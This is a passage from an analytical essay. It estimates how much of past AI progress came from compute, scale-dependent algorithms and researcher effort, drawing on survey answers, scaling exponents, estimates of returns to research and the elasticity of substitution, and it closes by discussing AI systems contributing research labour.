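This is an illustrative upper bound, and the assumption that the gain starts from nothing raises it the most. That assumption implies that the gain grows as compute to the power 0.52 (3.1 ÷ 6), but the experiments support a lower exponent. The reducible part of the loss scales as compute to the power −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.089 for the early-style transformer. To match a transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute to the power 1.33 (0.089 ÷ 0.067), so the transformer's advantage grows as compute to the power 0.33. On these curves, the advantage was already more than tenfold at a millionth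 of the 2023 compute level, and much of it would have survived a cut. The loss from halving compute growth then becomes 42%.

Forethought's comparison also suggests a loss smaller than the upper bound. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, it compares a 21,400-fold algorithmic gain along the historical path of compute with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. On a log scale, about half of the gain would have remained with no growth in compute, compared with only 12% in the upper-bound calculation.

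The calculation also assumes that researchers would have invented the same algorithms with less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the field may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because compute was growing. If compute had stayed scarce, researchers might have looked for methods that work well in small runs, which would make the loss of progress smaller.

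The Chinese company DeepSeek is a partial example of algorithmic progress with limited compute. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a 2025 guest post, DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours under US export controls, while Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on more powerful chips for a Llama model. But DeepSeek's most effective innovations worked best at large scale, so its gains still depended on scale.

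The loss could be larger under other assumptions. The total leaves out data improvements and any progress after 2023, some of which may also depend on scale, and less compute would have meant fewer research experiments. The results depend little on the size of the compute increase. Using Gundlach and colleagues' figure of seven orders of magnitude instead of six leaves the upper bound at 48% and raises the estimate for separate inputs to 33%.

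| Assumption about algorithmic gains | Loss if compute growth halves on a log scale | Loss if hardware price falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold, same spending |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of compute | 31% | 6% |
| Scale-dependent part grows as compute to the power 0.33 | 42% | 8% |
| Scale-dependent part grows as compute to the power 0.52 (upper bound) | 48% | 10% |

### Shares above 100%, and the price of hardware

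When algorithmic gains depend on scale, the contributions of compute and algorithms can add up to more than 100%. On the upper-bound assumptions, removing all growth in compute would eliminate 96% of the growth in effective compute, 63% directly and 33% by removing the scale that some algorithmic gains require. Removing all algorithmic progress would eliminate 37%, including the same 33%. The two losses add up to 133% because the shared 33% requires both inputs and is therefore counted in both losses.

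The same logic applies to the rectangle, whose area depends on both length and width, but here the quantities are measured. This logic explains only part of the survey's excess over 100%, since the 2016 medians implied 208% for hardware and algorithms together. It also explains little of the answer on algorithms. Halving algorithmic progress on a log scale would remove 19% of the growth in effective compute, while the median respondent expected to lose 50% of progress.

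The 48% figure for hardware is very close to the survey's median answer of 50%. However, if spending were unchanged, the smaller fall in hardware prices in the survey question would reduce compute only to a quarter, not to a thousandth. Even under the upper-bound assumptions, that reduction would remove only about 10% of the growth in effective compute.

The loss would reach 48% only if higher prices had also made developers spend 250 times less by the end of the period, which would be a very large effect. Cheap hardware could have increased spending by making early successes affordable, which then attracted investment. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related loop in which more capable AI raises economic output and so helps pay for more compute, but they do not estimate how much of past spending depended on hardware prices.

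Another obstacle is that the transformer appeared in 2017 and Chinchilla scaling in 2022, so neither could have affected progress between 2006 and 2016. The rise of deep learning in that decade may have been an earlier scale-dependent change, since neural networks gained a great deal from larger datasets and faster chips. However, Gundlach and colleagues started with the LSTM and did not test the innovations that led to it.

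## What half the researchers would have cost

The survey also asked how much less progress there would have been with half as much researcher effort. The median answer in 2016 was 30% less. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power *k*, halving the number leaves 0.5ᵏ of the progress. Setting this equal to 0.70 gives *k* = 0.51, and the 2022 median of 25% gives 0.42. By the same rule, doubling the number of researchers would have raised progress by 43% using the 2016 median, or 33% using the 2022 median.

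Extra researchers may add less than their share for several reasons. Teams working in parallel duplicate each other's work. A field that doubles in size may have to hire less able people, although the survey ruled this out by specifying researchers of the same quality. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and they wait longer for it when more of them share the same machines. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, one of whom described a backlog of experiments already.

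### Slower discovery, then a lower level

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In the form that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, it is

yearly gain in *A* = *c* × *R*ᵖ × *A*¹⁻ʰ

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *p* equals 1 if parallel work involves no duplication, and is lower if it does. The exponent *h* measures how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that researchers can make only once.

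Suddenly halving research effort immediately slows discovery by 50% if *p* is 1, or by 29% if *p* is 0.5. The 2016 median of 30% would be a reasonable estimate of this immediate slowdown.

However, the slowdown is temporary if the smaller field's effort keeps growing at the old rate from its lower base. At any given date, that field has found fewer of the easy ideas, so it has easier ones left to find. Its algorithms eventually improve as fast as before, but from a lower level.

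The size of the reduction depends on the returns to research (*p* ÷ *h* in the equation), the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency rises in the long run for each 1% rise in research effort. With returns of 1, half the effort eventually means half the efficiency. Epoch AI's 22,000-fold gain would shrink to 11,000-fold, a loss of about 7% on a log scale. At Ho and colleagues' preferred rate, the smaller field would be about eight months behind.

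Whether a decade is long enough to approach this result depends on how much algorithms improve in that time. If *p* and *h* are both 1, halving research effort reduces a *G*-fold gain to (*G* + 1) ÷ 2. A tenfold gain becomes 5.5-fold, a loss of 26% on a log scale. The loss is 15% for a 100-fold gain and the full 7% for a 22,000-fold gain. It would be 30% if algorithms improved only sixfold over the decade, far less than Epoch AI's rates imply.

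These percentages refer to algorithmic progress alone. Effective compute grew by 10.3 orders of magnitude between 2014 and 2023, and halving efficiency would remove 0.3 of those, or about 3%.

### Estimates of the returns to research

When algorithms improve at a steady rate, the returns to research equal the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put the returns at about 1, because they take both to be tripling each year. The figure for effort is partly an assumption. They cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grows two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. But they found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI models for research, and do not know how total research spending is split between people and machines.

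Tadepalli measures research effort by staff alone. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, staff grew about 2.4-fold per year. Efficiency improved about 2.5-fold per year on Tadepalli's pooled estimate, so the returns are 1.07. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) instead measures effort by the number of published papers and finds higher returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also concludes that AI software probably improves faster than research effort grows. The table adds an estimate for computer chess from Tadepalli's comparison of published figures, and shows the long-run loss each estimate would imply for a 22,000-fold gain.

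| Estimate | Returns to research | Range | Long-run loss of algorithmic progress from halved effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 6% |
| Tadepalli, laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 7% |
| Ho and Whitfill, image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 9% |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 13% |
| Forethought, several fields | none given | 1–4 | 7–28% |

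Even returns of 4 imply a loss slightly below the survey's 30%, and that is a loss of algorithmic progress, not of all progress.

Measuring research effort by counting papers on language processing omits ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that the transformer took from image recognition. Counting laboratory staff omits academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has grown more slowly than effort in companies, so including it would raise the estimated returns. This omission matters because the survey asked about the whole field. A laboratory that loses half its staff can still borrow ideas from everyone else, but halving the whole field would leave fewer ideas to borrow.

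Other errors may make the estimates too high. Ho suggested in the Epoch AI newsletter that much of the measured progress comes from better data and scale-dependent gains. If so, dividing all of it by research effort overstates what researchers achieved.

### How much weight researchers carry

Research effort includes both researchers' work and the compute used for experiments. Halving only the number of researchers therefore reduces research effort by less than half, and the size of the reduction depends on the relative weight of the two inputs.

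*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) models output as computing to the power 0.2 multiplied by the number of researchers to the power 0.8. Under this formula, halving the number of researchers would reduce output by 43%, while cutting computing to a quarter would reduce it by only 24%. The median answers in the 2016 survey instead gave hardware the larger effect, with 50% less progress if hardware progress were halved and 30% less if research effort were halved. The hardware comparison is closer than usual because Douglas and Verstyuk measure the total stock of US computing equipment, which grew almost entirely because prices fell.

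They based the exponents on the share of income that American research and development organisations pay to employees, about 80%, rather than estimating them from AI progress. In economic theory, an input's exponent equals its share of income if firms choose their inputs efficiently and markets are competitive. With these exponents, the formula predicts the long-run growth of papers and patents fairly well. Both double about every ten years, while computing doubles about every two.

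Performance on AI benchmarks fits less well. Douglas and Verstyuk combined 8,858 task-dataset pairs into an index, which doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. They suggest that AI's share of all computing has risen, though they had assumed it was constant. They cite as evidence Nvidia's revenue, which rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

Recent figures from AI laboratories nearly reverse the weights. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, which leaves one-third for researchers. With these weights, halving the number of researchers reduces research effort by 21% and slows discovery by at most that much. The implied exponent is at most 0.33, compared with 0.51 from the 2016 survey. An exponent of 0.51 would require researchers to have at least half of the weight. That is plausible for 2006 to 2016, when training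 runs were much cheaper, but hard to reconcile with the budgets of today's leading laboratories.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

Using a fixed exponent means assuming that each input can partly make up for a shortage of the other. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs replace each other easily if it is above 1, but a shortage of either increasingly limits output if it is below 1. At 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions.

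Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see whether the companies used more compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means that compute easily replaces researchers.

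They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so the relevant quantity is the number of such experiments a company can afford. The elasticity fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18), statistically indistinguishable from 0. The results differ because the price of a single operation fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of an experiment at the frontier rose faster than wages.

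Neither result is strong. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the estimates, but an error that changed over time could distort both. In the version with frontier experiments, the assumed ratio also fixes the number of experiments in advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. They call the findings on substitution inconclusive. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an earlier remark by Epoch AI that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

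When the cut is only a half, the elasticity matters less than this disagreement suggests. If researchers and compute carry equal weight and neither is in excess, halving the researchers reduces research effort by 27% at an elasticity of 2.58, 29% at 1 and 33% at 0.5. The loss approaches 50% only as the elasticity approaches 0. The elasticity becomes decisive when one input grows many times faster than the other, as it would if AI systems took over research.

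Forethought put that situation to its five interviewees in March 2024. They imagined that 30 digital copies replaced every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its recent pace. Research labour would rise 900-fold, but they expected progress to speed up only 2 to 20 times, mainly because experiments would still take time to run. These answers imply an exponent between 0.10 and 0.44, at which halving the researchers would slow progress by 7 to 26%. The exponent for a halving is probably higher, since compute would limit progress far more after a 900-fold increase in labour. There were also only five interviewees, and they came from the interviewers' own professional networks.

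Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) reason similarly in *Takeoff Forecast*. They guess that an AI system better than the best human programmers would speed up coding about 100-fold but algorithmic progress only about fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret them and choose the next ones.

How long researchers wait depends partly on how large their experiments have to be. In a guest post for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson treats the required size as a central question in the debate over self-improving AI. If improvements found in small models also work in large ones, more researchers can make up for scarce compute by running many small tests. One of Forethought's interviewees warned that some techniques work only in larger models.

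### Two inputs that grew together

The effects of researchers and compute are hard to separate in the historical record because both inputs grew quickly over the same years. Ho and Whitfill estimate that from 2022 to 2025 OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while algorithmic efficiency improved threefold. These figures imply returns of 1.3 if all the weight is on researchers, 0.85 if it is all on compute, and 0.96 if two-thirds of it is on compute.

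All of these weights therefore fit the record about equally well, but they predict very different effects from cutting researchers alone. Over a 22,000-fold gain, halving the number of researchers would eventually remove 9% of algorithmic progress if researchers had all the weight, 2% if they had a third of it, and none if only compute mattered.

An experiment could resolve this. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could randomly vary both staff and compute, though this would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Answers to the last question, which had no counterpart in the 2016 survey, would show how far the two inputs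 depend on each other.

### Counting researchers when AI does research

In the decade the 2016 survey covered, researchers were people, and one could in principle count them. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025, though they consider 2024 a borderline case.

Evidence of AI's contribution has grown since then. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much more value they created with AI tools. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the reported gains as 1.4- to 2-fold. They also cite a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic staff, which they consider very likely an overestimate. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

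In Whitfill and Wu's model, once an AI system can fully replace a researcher, the effective number of researchers is the number of people plus the number of AI copies the company can run. The number of copies rises with available compute and algorithmic efficiency. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms would then both increase the effective number of researchers, so three of the survey's five inputs would no longer be separate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans.

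Adding people and AI systems together also assumes that quantity can replace quality. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do. Extra AI labour directly helps only with the tasks AI can do, so the human tasks can limit progress however many AI copies a company runs. Halving the number of human researchers could then slow progress a lot, even if they were a tiny fraction of the combined total.
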